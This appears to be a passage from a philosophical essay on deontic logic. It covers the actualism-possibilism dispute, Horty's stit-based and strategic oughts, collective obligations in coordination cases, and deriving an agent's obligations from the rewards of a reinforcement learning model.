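The best outcome of an action often depends on what the agent does next, which she can control, unlike how Ruth's coin lands or where the miners are. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and many philosophers discuss Jackson and Pargetter's version from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites the professor to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write the review. If he accepts, he will be able to write it, but he would keep putting it off, and the book would never get a review.

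| What the professor does | What happens to the book | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | It gets the best review | 10 |
| Declines | It gets a mediocre review | 5 |
| Accepts and never writes | It gets no review | 0 |

The values are the same as in Ruth's gamble, but Ruth cannot ensure that she wins, whereas the professor can write the review if he chooses to. The dispute is about whether he ought to accept, though everyone agrees that he ought to write the review if he does.

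### What he can do and what he would do

Possibilists think that the professor ought to accept. They hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she can carry out over the rest of her life. Feldman's theory is of this kind, since the professor can reach the world in which he writes the review by making two choices, each of which will be open to him when the time comes. The best argument for possibilism is that he has no excuse. If he declined and told the editor, "I would only have put it off," he would be citing something he could avoid doing, unlike an illness or a broken wrist.

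Actualists think that he ought to decline. On their view, an agent ought to take the option that would lead to the best outcome, given what she would actually choose later. If the professor accepted, the book would get no review, and if he declined, it would get a mediocre one. If he were deciding whether to pass the invitation on to a colleague who never finishes anything, he would have to take that habit into account. Actualists see no reason why he should ignore the same fact about himself.

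Christopher Woodard supports actualism with a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. A nervous traveller would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. It seems implausible that she ought to buy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats prudence and morality alike, because in both the agent's duty depends on what she can control. This reply makes possibilism consistent, but it does not make buying the ticket seem more sensible.

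Both sides usually assume there is a fact about what the professor would freely do if he accepted, and they agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether "accept and write" is among the options that matter when he answers the editor.

### Why "ought" stops distributing over "and"

Actualism has an awkward consequence for logic, which appears when we apply it both to accepting and to the longer course of action:

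1. If the professor accepted and wrote the review, the result would be worth 10, which is better than anything else he could bring about. So he ought to accept and write.
2. If he accepted, he would not write, and the result would be worth 0. If he declined, it would be worth 5. So he ought not to accept.

In *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, Chung (2019) gives the same pair of judgments. If both are true, "ought" does not distribute over "and", because it can be true that someone ought to do A and B but false that he ought to do A. Accepting and writing entails accepting, so inheritance fails too.

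The dispute grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarians who accept this rule contradict themselves. If doing A and B together is best, the rule implies that an agent ought to do A and ought to do B. For a utilitarian, A must then have better results than every alternative, including B, and B must have better results than A. Lars Bergström replied that A and B are not alternatives if the agent can do both. Harold Zellner then found a case that this reply does not resolve. Tom can drive to campus and teach, which is best, or lend his car to a couple for a date. If he drove to campus, he would skip his class, which is worst. Driving to campus is part of the best thing he can do, but lending the car would have better results.

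The professor's case therefore bears on step 4 of the argument from the best outcome to the duty. The best outcome still possible is that he accepts and writes, which requires him to accept. Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept, so for them all five steps succeed. Actualists agree that he ought to accept and write but do not take step 4, which Jackson's semantics for the ought-to-be allows. In Ruth's case, one could explain the failure of inheritance by saying that winning was never up to her. But the professor can do everything the best outcome requires, and actualists still deny that he ought to accept.

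The professor also seems to have duties that he cannot fulfil together, since he cannot both accept and decline. Jackson and Pargetter agree that a theory must not make it impossible to do everything one ought, and they argue that theirs does not. Their explanation, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. So if he does accept and write, he had no duty to decline, and he has done everything he ought to do.

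This answers the charge that he is bound to do wrong. It helps him less when he replies to the editor, because he still has both duties then and the theory does not tell him which to act on. Jackson and Pargetter can say that the duties are answers to different questions. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish evaluating options from choosing which set of options to evaluate. He ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if they are whole courses of action.

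But what someone ought to do can then depend too much on which options we compare. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and that he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If we compare only gambling with not gambling, the answer is that he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work, which would be better. Critics call this the lumping problem, because "not gambling" lumps the best option together with the worst. Jackson and Pargetter can rightly add that he ought to go to work when we list all three options, but this suggests that we should have used the longer list from the start.

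### Accepting when the result would be a disaster

Possibilism avoids these logical problems, but it can imply that someone ought to take the first step towards a foreseeable disaster. Suppose the professor is asked to check a manual of drug doses. If he accepts and doesn't check it, an error will kill hundreds of patients. If he declines, a competent colleague will find the error. Possibilists still hold that he ought to accept if his own check would be slightly better than the colleague's, however many patients would die, because he is able to do the work.

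Possibilists usually reply that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to check the manual. This resembles Anne's duty to call her aunt if she does not come. But by the time Anne ought to call, it is settled that she has stayed at home, whereas it isn't yet settled that the professor won't check the manual when he answers the editor. If the mere fact that he would not check it gives him a duty to decline, possibilists have accepted the actualist's conclusion in different words. Otherwise, his only unconditional duty is still to accept.

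Advice raises a similar problem. A friend who knows the professor well ought to tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Feldman denies that this follows, since the best advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. But the professor's friend does not seem to be tricking him. He could accept her advice, understand why she gave it, and reach the same conclusion without her.

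Possibilism can also let people neglect their faults. In an example from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Andy can play video games or read Peter Singer tonight, and either way he can give to charity tomorrow. Playing games and then giving is as good as reading Singer and then giving, so possibilism permits him to play games. But if he plays games, he will spend the money on more games, and if he reads Singer, he will give it away. Actualists can explain why he ought to read Singer, even though reading philosophy bores him.

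### Declining because of one's own faults

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. A punctual colleague with the same invitation would have a duty to accept, but the professor escapes that duty because he is lazy. He escapes it even if he would fail to write only because he has already decided not to bother. Jackson and Pargetter can partly answer this, since on their view he still has a duty to accept and write, which he will violate. Actualists who think his only duty is to decline cannot give this answer, and must say that if he declines, he has done everything he ought to do.

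More serious crimes make the objection stronger. Suppose that if a murderer kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, and if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. He can refrain on both days. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, because one death is better than ten. A spectator who could not stop him might reasonably hope for fewer deaths. But it is very hard to believe that the murderer has a duty to kill one person just because he would otherwise kill ten, when he could choose to kill nobody.

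Duties can also depend in odd ways on what the agent would do after declining. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, examines Goble's comparative logic of "ought" and shows that an agent's duty can change while the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose that if the professor declines, he must also suggest a substitute, and that the book's author will suffer if he does not, with a value of −5. If he would suggest someone, he ought to decline. If he would be too lazy even for that, he ought to accept, even though he still would not write the review, because accepting would lead to 0 and declining would lead to −5.

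### What he can settle now

Smith thought that some of these problems come from treating the agent's present conduct as if it were already fixed. In one of her cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate, which would disrupt the traffic less. Since she is not going to accelerate, it seems she ought to stay in her lane. But if she accelerates and stays in her lane, she will hit the truck. Jones controls her lane and her speed at the same time, so we should compare complete combinations of what she can do now, and the best is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

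Douglas Portmore's securitism extends this idea to actions that take time. Roughly, a course of action is securable for an agent if there is an intention she could form now that would lead her to carry it out, given attitudes that it is permissible for her to have. The agent ought to do whatever belongs to every permissible course of action that she can secure. This gives different verdicts on two versions of the professor's case:

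- The professor would never write if he merely said yes, but he would write if he decided now to accept and to start on Monday. He can secure the best course, so he ought to accept.
- Whatever he decided now, he would abandon the decision later. He cannot secure the best course, so he ought to decline.

Neither version is a case where "ought" fails to distribute over "and". In the first, he ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept. In the second, he has no duty now to accept and write, but if he accepts anyway and can later make himself write, he will then have a duty to write.

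The distinction seems important, and the original description of the case can easily be read either way. In the first version, the professor's prediction that he will not write is a poor excuse, because he could make it false by deciding to write. In the second, the prediction is more like information about another person. Securitists can explain why actualism seems too lenient in the first version and possibilism too rigid in the second.

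But the original objection to actualism still applies in the second version. If no intention the murderer could form today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, securitism may require him to kill one person now. Jacob Ross raises another difficulty with the case of Sally, who has an excellent character. Kidnappers are going to corrupt it, and in five years she will be tempted to kill. Nothing she can intend now would ensure that she then kills nobody, but she can ensure that she kills only one person. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person in five years' time. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain, and she ought then to kill nobody. Ross revises the view so that, from the start, she ought to kill nobody when that time comes.

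Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, instead propose two moral oughts, to keep the benefits of both possibilism and actualism. They develop two versions of this hybrid view, Dual Obligations Hybridism and Single Obligation Hybridism. The professor ought to do the best he can over time, which includes accepting, but there is a second sense in which he ought to decline because he would not write if he accepted. Michael McKinsey proposed something similar in 1979, with a primary obligation to follow the best course and further obligations to follow the next best if one is not going to do better. On McKinsey's view, the professor's primary obligation is to accept and write, and his secondary obligation is to decline.

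Distinguishing two oughts lets us criticise the professor for his laziness without wishing that he had accepted, which seems the right attitude to take toward him. It is less clear that the two oughts settle his choice, because he still has to decide which one to follow when he replies to the editor, and he cannot follow both.

### Duties over a sequence of choices

In stit logic, the professor first chooses whether to accept or decline. If he accepts, he chooses at a later moment whether to write. Under Horty's dominance ought, he may either accept or decline, because his later choice counts in the same way as the coin in Ruth's gamble. This verdict differs from both the possibilist's and the actualist's.

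Nair points out that, strangely, the professor has no dominance duty to avoid accepting and then failing to write, though surely he ought to avoid this. Accepting is undominated, and it does not guarantee that he will write. The ought applies to one choice at a time, and when he decides whether to accept, he cannot yet choose whether to write.

Horty therefore adds duties that cover several choices. In *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his book, he introduces strategies, which are plans that assign an available action to each moment the agent may reach. The professor has three: accept and then write, accept and then not write, and decline. Horty compares strategies by dominance, much as he compares single actions. In a simple case like this one, the agent strategically ought to see to it that A when every undominated strategy guarantees A.

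Each of the professor's strategies leads to exactly one history, and the strategy of accepting and writing leads to the best one. That strategy dominates the other two, so he strategically ought to accept and write. He accepts in every history in which he follows it, so he also strategically ought to accept. This result agrees with possibilism, and "ought" still distributes over "and".

However, a duty to follow the best strategy need not yield an ordinary dominance duty to take its first step. The strategy dominates the alternatives because it rules out the history in which he accepts and never writes. The first step alone doesn't rule out that history. It therefore fails the condition for a duty that the five steps leave out, that K must dominate every alternative, even though the whole strategy meets it.

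Even the strategic duty requires more than a best possible outcome. Suppose the editor may reject the professor's review when it arrives, too late to find another reviewer, an outcome worth 2. The strategy of accepting and writing could then lead to a history worth 10 or one worth 2, so it no longer dominates declining, which is still worth 5. The professor therefore has no strategic duty to accept, even though he still accepts and writes in the best history.

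We also have to decide how many of the agent's later choices a strategy should cover. Horty leaves this open by making strategic duties depend on a "field of concern", a set of histories that limits which later choices count. If the field includes only the present moment, the strategic ought is equivalent to the ordinary dominance ought. Nair suggests that the field should contain the choices the agent's present intentions control. On this view, the professor ought to accept if he can now form an intention that would get the review written, because the field then includes both choices. Otherwise it includes only the first, and he has no duty to accept.

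This brings Horty close to Portmore, but they still differ on the second version. Portmore thinks the professor ought to decline, whereas on Nair's proposal the professor may do as he likes. They differ because Portmore relies on a fact about what the professor would do. In Horty's framework, the future is open, so there is no such fact when the professor answers the editor. Horty suggests that actualists may have in mind a conditional duty to decline given that he will not write. Nair objects that possibilists accept this duty too, so it cannot be what the two sides disagree about.

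In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman also look for an answer that allows the future to be open. One way is to assign a probability to the professor's writing instead of claiming that he would not write. Under the expected ought, he then ought to accept only if that probability is above 0.5, the same threshold as for Ruth's bet.

The logician Sven Ove Hansson objects to using probabilities of one's own choices in this way. If you are deciding whether to keep some extra income or give it to charity, he argues, the probability that you will keep it should not influence you, because then you would not be treating both options as open. This is convincing for a choice you are making now or a later one you can settle now. It is less convincing if nothing the professor decides today will affect whether he writes in the spring. He can still deliberate about writing when spring comes, but today he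 has to plan around what he is likely to do, as he would with an unreliable co-author.

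## When the best outcome depends on what other people do

Unlike the professor's future self, an unreliable co-author has duties of her own, and she may be planning around the professor while he plans around her. When several people together determine an outcome, the best outcome may require something of each of them, and it is not obvious that any of them has a duty to do their part.

### Two drivers on a one-lane road

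Nora and Paul are driving towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or signal. Each can swerve or drive on. They can swerve in only one direction, so they crash if both swerve or if neither does. Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, discussed the case in 1976, as did Lloyd Humberstone in 1983. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, quote Horty's version, in which avoiding the crash is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0.

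| | Paul swerves | Paul drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Nora swerves | 0 | 1 |
| Nora drives on | 1 | 0 |

It ought to be that exactly one of Nora and Paul swerves. But Nora swerves in one of the two best histories and drives on in the other, so neither action is necessary for the best outcome. The five steps stop at step 3, and Nora has no duty to do either under the identity thesis. She has none under the dominance ought either, because swerving is better than driving on if Paul drives on, and worse if he swerves.

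Under what Horty calls dominance act utilitarianism, an action is right when no alternative dominates it. He contrasts this with orthodox act utilitarianism, under which an action is right when no alternative would have had a better result given what the other agents actually do. On the orthodox view, an agent ought to see to it that A when every right action guarantees A, so Nora ought to swerve if Paul drives on, and to drive on if he swerves.

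Because Paul chooses at the same moment as Nora, his choice varies from one history to another, and so does her orthodox duty. In Horty's framework, this means that on the orthodox view there is no single thing she ought to do at the moment when she has to act. Her dominance duties, if she had any, would be the same on every history through that moment.

Orthodox duties are also strange when both drivers get it wrong. Suppose both swerve and crash. Each ought to have driven on, given that the other swerved. But if both had driven on, they would also have crashed.

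Philosophers speak of moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how we judge what she did. If Nora swerves, then on the orthodox view Paul's choice determines whether she acted rightly, although her choice and her reasons are the same either way. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, Horty thinks that the orthodox ought applies when we look back on the event, and the dominance ought when we look ahead to it. If they collide, Nora may say afterwards that she ought to have driven on, and she may reasonably regret that she didn't. But nobody can blame her, because either choice could have led to a collision. In his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, McNamara suggests that this distinction may explain why people waver about such cases.

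This explains people's later judgments, but it leaves Nora without advice. Probabilities help if something distinguishes the two drivers. If Nora thinks that Paul will probably drive on, she ought to swerve under the expected ought, and a rule giving priority to the driver going uphill could give both drivers matching expectations. Without such a rule, they are in the same position and may well reason alike. If each swerves with probability p, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one swerves is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

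### Two people with buttons

If Nora and Paul both satisfy orthodox act utilitarianism, they at least avoid the crash. The philosopher Donald Regan showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that people who all satisfy this theory can still fall short of the best they could do together. In his example, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and the value of the outcome depends on who pushes.

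| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Whiff pushes in the only best history, so it ought to be that he pushes, and by the identity thesis he has a duty to push. He has this duty even if Poof is almost certain not to push and Whiff's pushing would therefore probably reduce the result from 6 to 0. The identity thesis goes wrong here much as it does in Ruth's gamble, with Poof's choice in place of the coin.

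Horty's two tests do not give Whiff an unconditional duty to push:

- By the dominance test, he may do either, because pushing is better if Poof pushes (10 against 0) and worse if Poof does not (0 against 6). The same is true of Poof. All four combinations are therefore permissible, including the two worth nothing.
- By the orthodox test, he ought to push if Poof pushes, and ought not to push if Poof doesn't. If neither pushes, each has done exactly what he ought to do, and together they get 6 when they could have had 10.

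Adding probabilities does not remove the problem. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability q, pushing has an expected value of 10q and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − q), so he ought to push if q is above 0.375. If each expects the other not to push, then neither will push, both will have done what they ought to do given their expectations, and both will have predicted correctly.

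### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

Regan wanted a theory with a stronger guarantee. Whoever satisfies it, and however few they are, the people who satisfy it should between them produce the best result they can, given what everyone else does. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating. Roughly, an agent has to do four things:

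1. Be ready to take part in whatever joint action turns out to be best.
2. Find out who else is ready in the same way.
3. Work out how the people who aren't ready will behave.
4. Identify the best combination of actions open to those who are ready, given that behaviour, and do his or her own part in it.

If Whiff and Poof are both ready to co-operate, they both push. If Poof is sulking and will not push, Whiff does best by not pushing, and the theory permits him to accept an outcome worth 6. If Poof pushes on a whim, Whiff should push too. Regan's theory starts from the best outcome that willing people can achieve, given what unwilling people will do, whereas the five steps start from the best outcome still possible.

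The main drawback is that an agent cannot satisfy the theory just by acting in the right way. If Whiff leans on his button by accident while Poof is pushing, the outcome is the best possible, but Whiff has not done what the theory requires. Regan argued that this drawback is unavoidable, because no theory that requires only certain behaviour can provide the guarantee he wanted. The button example is enough to show why. Suppose that a theory requires only certain behaviour, that it provides the guarantee, and that each person can satisfy it whatever the other does.

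1. Suppose Poof does not push. If Whiff pushed, the result would be 0. Whiff could not then be satisfying the theory, because he could have got 6 on his own, and he and Poof could have got 10 together.
2. Whiff must be able to satisfy the theory somehow, so he satisfies it by not pushing.
3. By the same reasoning, when Whiff does not push, Poof satisfies the theory by not pushing.
4. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. But they get 6 when they could have had 10, which contradicts the guarantee.

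This argument doesn't apply to Regan's own theory, which also requires people to be ready to co-operate. If neither pushes, then on this theory at least one of them is at fault, because two people who had followed the procedure would both have pushed. This criticism seems right, since they could have had 10 and each was waiting for the other.

The theory also requires agents to know a lot. Whiff has to know whether Poof is ready to co-operate, while Poof is trying to find out the same about Whiff. When there are several best combinations of actions, willingness to co-operate is not enough. Nora and Paul may both be ready to co-operate and know that exactly one of them should swerve, but they have no time to settle which one.

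### What a group ought to do

We could instead give the duty to the pair. In stit logic, a group's action combines one action from each member, and it leaves open only the histories that all the members' actions leave open. The group sees to it that A when A holds in all of those histories. Horty defines a group's dominance duties the same way as an individual's, with the choices of non-members as the cases.

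Whiff and Poof together ought to see to it that both push, and Nora and Paul together ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. Each pair includes everyone whose choice matters, and chance plays no part, so each action the pair can take has a single outcome. The dominance ought and the ought-to-be therefore coincide for each pair, as they do for a lone agent whose actions all have single outcomes, and the inference from the best outcome to the pair's duty is valid.

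Even when a group ought to bring about the best outcome, its members may have no duty to do their parts. As McNamara puts it, Horty examines whether a member ought to do something if the group ought to see to a result and can do so only if that member does it. In the buttons case, the answer is no under the dominance ought, because the pair can get 10 only if Whiff pushes, and he has no duty to push. In the drivers' case, the pair has a duty, but neither driver has any, apart from empty ones like seeing to it that two and two make four.

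A group can also fail while its members do their duty. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's notes, Rick and Morty are organising a party, and it would be good to invite both A and B.

| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick slacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inviting A and inviting B each dominate slacking, and neither dominates the other. So Rick and Morty each ought to invite someone. If both invite A, each has done his duty, but the pair has failed in its duty to see that both A and B are invited.

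The reverse can happen too. Suppose Rick and Morty are guests at a party, and their host will be pleased if either brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer.

| | Morty brings wine | Morty brings beer | Morty brings nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick brings wine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rick brings snacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rick brings nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wine pleases the host whatever Morty brings, so it dominates Rick's other options and he ought to bring it. The same goes for Morty. If Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, both have violated their duties, even though together they have done as well as they could. The dominance verdict seems reasonable in this case, because Rick took a needless risk that Morty would bring nothing and was lucky that Morty brought beer.

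On the orthodox view, Rick did nothing wrong, because Morty brought beer, and snacks went as well with that as wine did. This illustrates a result of Horty's that Bartha reports in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*. If a group's choice is right by the orthodox test, so is each member's choice. If a member's choice were wrong, that member could have improved the result by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. The group would then have had a better combination available, so its choice would not have been right. The converse fails, because when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each one's choice passes the test but their choice as a group does not.

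The dominance ought gives no such guarantee, but it does allow all the members to do their duty while the group gets a best outcome, provided that there are finitely many actions and each combination has a single outcome. We start with a combination that is best for the group, given what outsiders do. If one member's action in it is dominated, we replace it with an undominated action that dominates it. This cannot make the result worse, and we can repeat it for each of the other members. The final combination is still best for the group, and every member does his or her duty in it. At the first party, for example, Rick can invite A and Morty can invite B. But the members have no assurance that doing their separate duties will lead to that combination.

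### Doing one's part in a plan

Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, develop Horty's theory for groups, using models in which every combination of actions is either ideal or not ideal. They find that if a group ought to see to it that A, then no smaller group within it, and no single member, ought to see to it that not-A. They also find that two groups with no members in common cannot have contradictory duties.

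Overlapping groups can have conflicting duties. Suppose a man is drowning far from the shore. Angela swims very well, Bob swims moderately, and Charlotte swims badly but is the only one who can operate a dinghy. Angela and Bob can save the man if both swim to him, and Bob and Charlotte can save him if both take the dinghy. So Angela and Bob together ought to swim, while Bob and Charlotte together ought to take the dinghy. Bob cannot help to fulfil both duties. The three of them as a group have neither duty, since either rescue would save the man.

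Regan claimed that when a group produces the best consequences, so do all the smaller groups within it, and that this is equivalent to there being no conflict between larger and smaller groups. Tamminga and Hindriks translate both statements into claims about dominance duties and find that they are not equivalent. The no-conflict claim holds, but a group's duty need not be a duty of the smaller groups within it. This doesn't refute Regan on his own terms, because he was talking about which groups produce the best consequences given what others do. On that orthodox reading, his first claim is true for the reason just given for individual members.

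To connect a group's duties to its members, Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish individual obligations from member obligations. An agent fulfils her individual obligation by taking one of her own undominated actions. She has a member obligation once her group has adopted a plan for fulfilling its duty, and she fulfils it by doing her part. Suppose Angela and Bob will save a man if they both swim or both take the boat, but not if they split up. They agree to swim. If Angela then takes the boat, she fulfils her individual obligation, since neither of her actions dominates the other, but she violates her member obligation.

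The two obligations can also conflict. If Rick and Morty agree on snacks and beer, Rick's part in the plan is to bring snacks, although he has an individual duty to bring wine. Tamminga and Hindriks accept that either kind of obligation may outweigh the other. Here the conflict seems to come from ignoring the agreement when comparing Rick's options. If Rick can rely on Morty to bring beer, the risk that made wine the better choice is gone. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf examine when a plan coordinates the members of a group and how publicly adopting it changes the situation in which they act. A plan that merely told Angela and Bob to swim or take the boat would not help them coordinate.

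A plan can explain why Whiff ought to push once he and Poof have agreed to push, but not why they ought to agree. Tamminga and Hindriks cite Virginia Held's view that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to decide what to do together. That is plausible for the rescuers on the beach, but not for Nora and Paul, who have no chance to decide together.

In Horty's theory, any set of agents can have a duty, including strangers who have never heard of one another. But in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson argue that people have an obligation together only if each is able, in that situation, to see it from the group's perspective and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. Even then, they hold, the group's obligation does not imply that any individual has an obligation to contribute.

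### Whether group duties reduce to individual ones

The examples so far show that "each member acts permissibly" does not mean the same as "the group acts permissibly". A more complicated statement about the members might still be equivalent to the claim about the group. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte (2020) approach this question in *Expressivity results for deontic logics of collective agency* by classifying twenty-seven fragments of a logic of group action according to what each can express.

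They have also proved that, for a group with two or more members, no statement in a certain language for describing individuals is equivalent to "the group acts permissibly". Acting permissibly means doing something that no alternative dominates. In this language, we can say that something is settled, that an individual sees to it that something is so, and that an individual acts permissibly, and we can combine these statements with "not" and "and". The result holds even if we consider only situations that satisfy some consistent set of background laws, as long as those laws are also about individuals.

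Suppose two people can each go to the north gate or the south gate. In the first example they are friends who ought to meet, and in the second they are guards who ought to cover both gates. Dominance doesn't rank either person's options in either example. If both people go to the north gate, the two examples are the same in everything the individual language can express about where they are, what they see to and whether they act permissibly. But only the friends have done, as a pair, what they ought to do.

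Adding a background law cannot rule out one of the examples, because the proof gives every action a red and a blue version. One construction makes every combination in which the group's members choose different colours non-ideal, and another makes every such combination ideal. These changes leave every individual statement as it was, because each person's red and blue versions are equally good from that person's point of view. But mixing colours can make a permissible group action impermissible, or the reverse. *Conditional expressivity and collective deontic admissibility* extends the result to much richer languages and explains that the result is stronger than the usual proofs that one statement cannot express another, because those proofs do not allow for background laws.

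The result assumes that there are finitely many agents and actions, that a group is just a set of individuals, and that its action is just the combination of theirs. These assumptions favour the reduction, yet it still fails. The choice of language matters more. In the individual language we cannot state which combinations of actions are ideal, and this is exactly what distinguishes the friends from the guards. If we add the ordinary ought-to-be, we can recover the duties of the group that contains everybody, because in these models that group ought to see to it that A exactly when it ought to be that A. Tamminga and his colleagues accept that a different language about individuals might permit a reduction. They have shown that we cannot derive a group's duties from its members' duties, which leaves open whether we can derive them from facts about the members and the value of what they may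 do.

### One ranking for everyone

In all these cases, the people agree about which outcomes are better. Bartha objects that Horty's single scale of value leaves no room for a prisoner's dilemma, in which people pursue their own interests and all end up worse off than they could have been. The later work has the same limitation. Van de Putte (2019) explains in *It Takes Two to Tango* that all agents in these models receive the same payoff, either 1 or 0, and concedes that this is arguably too simple for real coordination problems.

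Suppose two skippers fish in the same bay, and each can either limit their catch or overfish. For each outcome, the first number is its value to the first skipper and the second is its value to the second skipper.

| | The second limits | The second overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| The first limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The first overfishes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each skipper ranks the outcomes by his own number, overfishing dominates. It gives him 4 instead of 3 if the other limits his catch, and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. Both overfish and get 2, although both could have had 3. Suppose instead that both rank the outcomes by the sum of their numbers. The total is 6 if both limit their catch, 5 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. Limiting the catch now dominates, so the dilemma disappears, and the skippers reach the best outcome when both do their duty.

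A utilitarian may see nothing wrong with this, since the skippers' duty is to limit the catch, and the dilemma only explains why they are tempted not to. Bentzen similarly distinguishes stit models from games by saying that the values in his models do not represent instrumental rationality. But Bartha wants a deontic logic that can be used to compare utilitarianism with other moral theories, especially contractarian ones, which base morality on terms that people with different interests could accept.

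With a shared ranking, a group and its members can always all fulfil their duties together. His proposal to give each agent a separate ranking would remove some of this harmony. Suppose one outcome is better for the pair than another only if it is at least as good for both skippers and better for one. Then the only combination that is worse for the pair than some other is the one where both overfish, so the pair ought to see to it that at least one skipper limits his catch. But if each skipper's duty follows his own ranking, each ought to overfish, and if both do, the pair fails in its duty.

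Such conflicts can also arise among people who are not selfish. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described parents who can each save either their own child from some harm or another parent's child from a greater one. Many people think that parents ought to put their own children first. If every parent does so, every child may suffer the greater harm, and all the children would have been better off if the parents had saved one another's children. A utilitarian can deny that parents have this duty, but a logic with only one ranking cannot represent the view that they do.

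## Reading obligations off the reward of a learning agent

The numbers in the examples so far are made up, but designers of reinforcement learning agents have to choose such numbers in practice. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its designer decides how much reward each situation earns. These rewards give a ranking of outcomes, and some computer scientists have asked whether we can use that ranking to work out what the agent ought to do.

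### From rewards to a tree of histories

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for entering each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism, a version of stit logic for agents of this kind. They unroll an MDP into a tree:

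- Each visit to a state becomes a moment, so a state that the agent enters three times becomes three moments.
- Each complete run of the process becomes a history.
- Each action becomes the set of histories it leaves open.
- The value of a history is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards count for less, because a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

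Other people have no choices of their own in this tree. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), which uses the same logic, treats all other agents as part of the environment's uncertainty. The duties of groups are therefore left out.

The quality of an action K, written Q(K), is its expected value on the assumption that the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. To compute it, we take each moment m′ that K may lead to, find the highest Q of any action available there, and average these figures by probability:

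Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

Where the agent has no further choices that matter, Q(K) is the average value of the histories in K. The agent ought to see to it that A when every action with the highest Q guarantees A. This is the expected ought that we applied to Ruth's bet, extended to agents who act more than once. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if histories get their values from discounted rewards, the actions with the highest Q are exactly the ones that are optimal by the Bellman equation, the standard test in reinforcement learning.

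The logic can also express more of what an agent can guarantee. Horty's driver cannot have a duty to see to it that she arrives, because another car might block the road. But in Expected Act Utilitarianism, A can be a claim about probability, such as "the agent reaches the goal with probability at least 0.99", and an action can guarantee that even when it cannot guarantee arrival. This seems an improvement, because it lets us say that the driver ought to make her arrival very likely, which is close to what people expect of her.

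### A choice between two actions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a choice between two actions. K2 leads with equal probability to a history worth 10 or one worth 5, so Q(K2) is 7.5. K1 leads to a second choice, between a sure 7 and a gamble that yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The gamble is worth 6.8 on average, so the sure 7 is better and Q(K1) is 7. The agent therefore ought to take K2.

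Now suppose that the chance of getting 10 from K2 is lower.

| Chance of 10 after K2 | Q(K2) | Q(K1) | The agent ought to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | K2 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7 | either |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 7 | K1 |

In all three rows, the best history still possible is worth 10, and the agent can reach it only through K2. The identity thesis therefore implies that the agent ought to take K2 every time. The agent has no duty to take either action under the dominance ought, because K1 may turn out better or worse than K2. In the last row, Expected Act Utilitarianism implies that the agent ought to take K1, and so give up any chance of the best outcome.

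An agent that maximises expected reward therefore does not reason from the best outcome to the action. It chooses the action with the highest average reward, although people often describe it as aiming at the highest reward it can get. The five steps are no more valid for such an agent than for Ruth.

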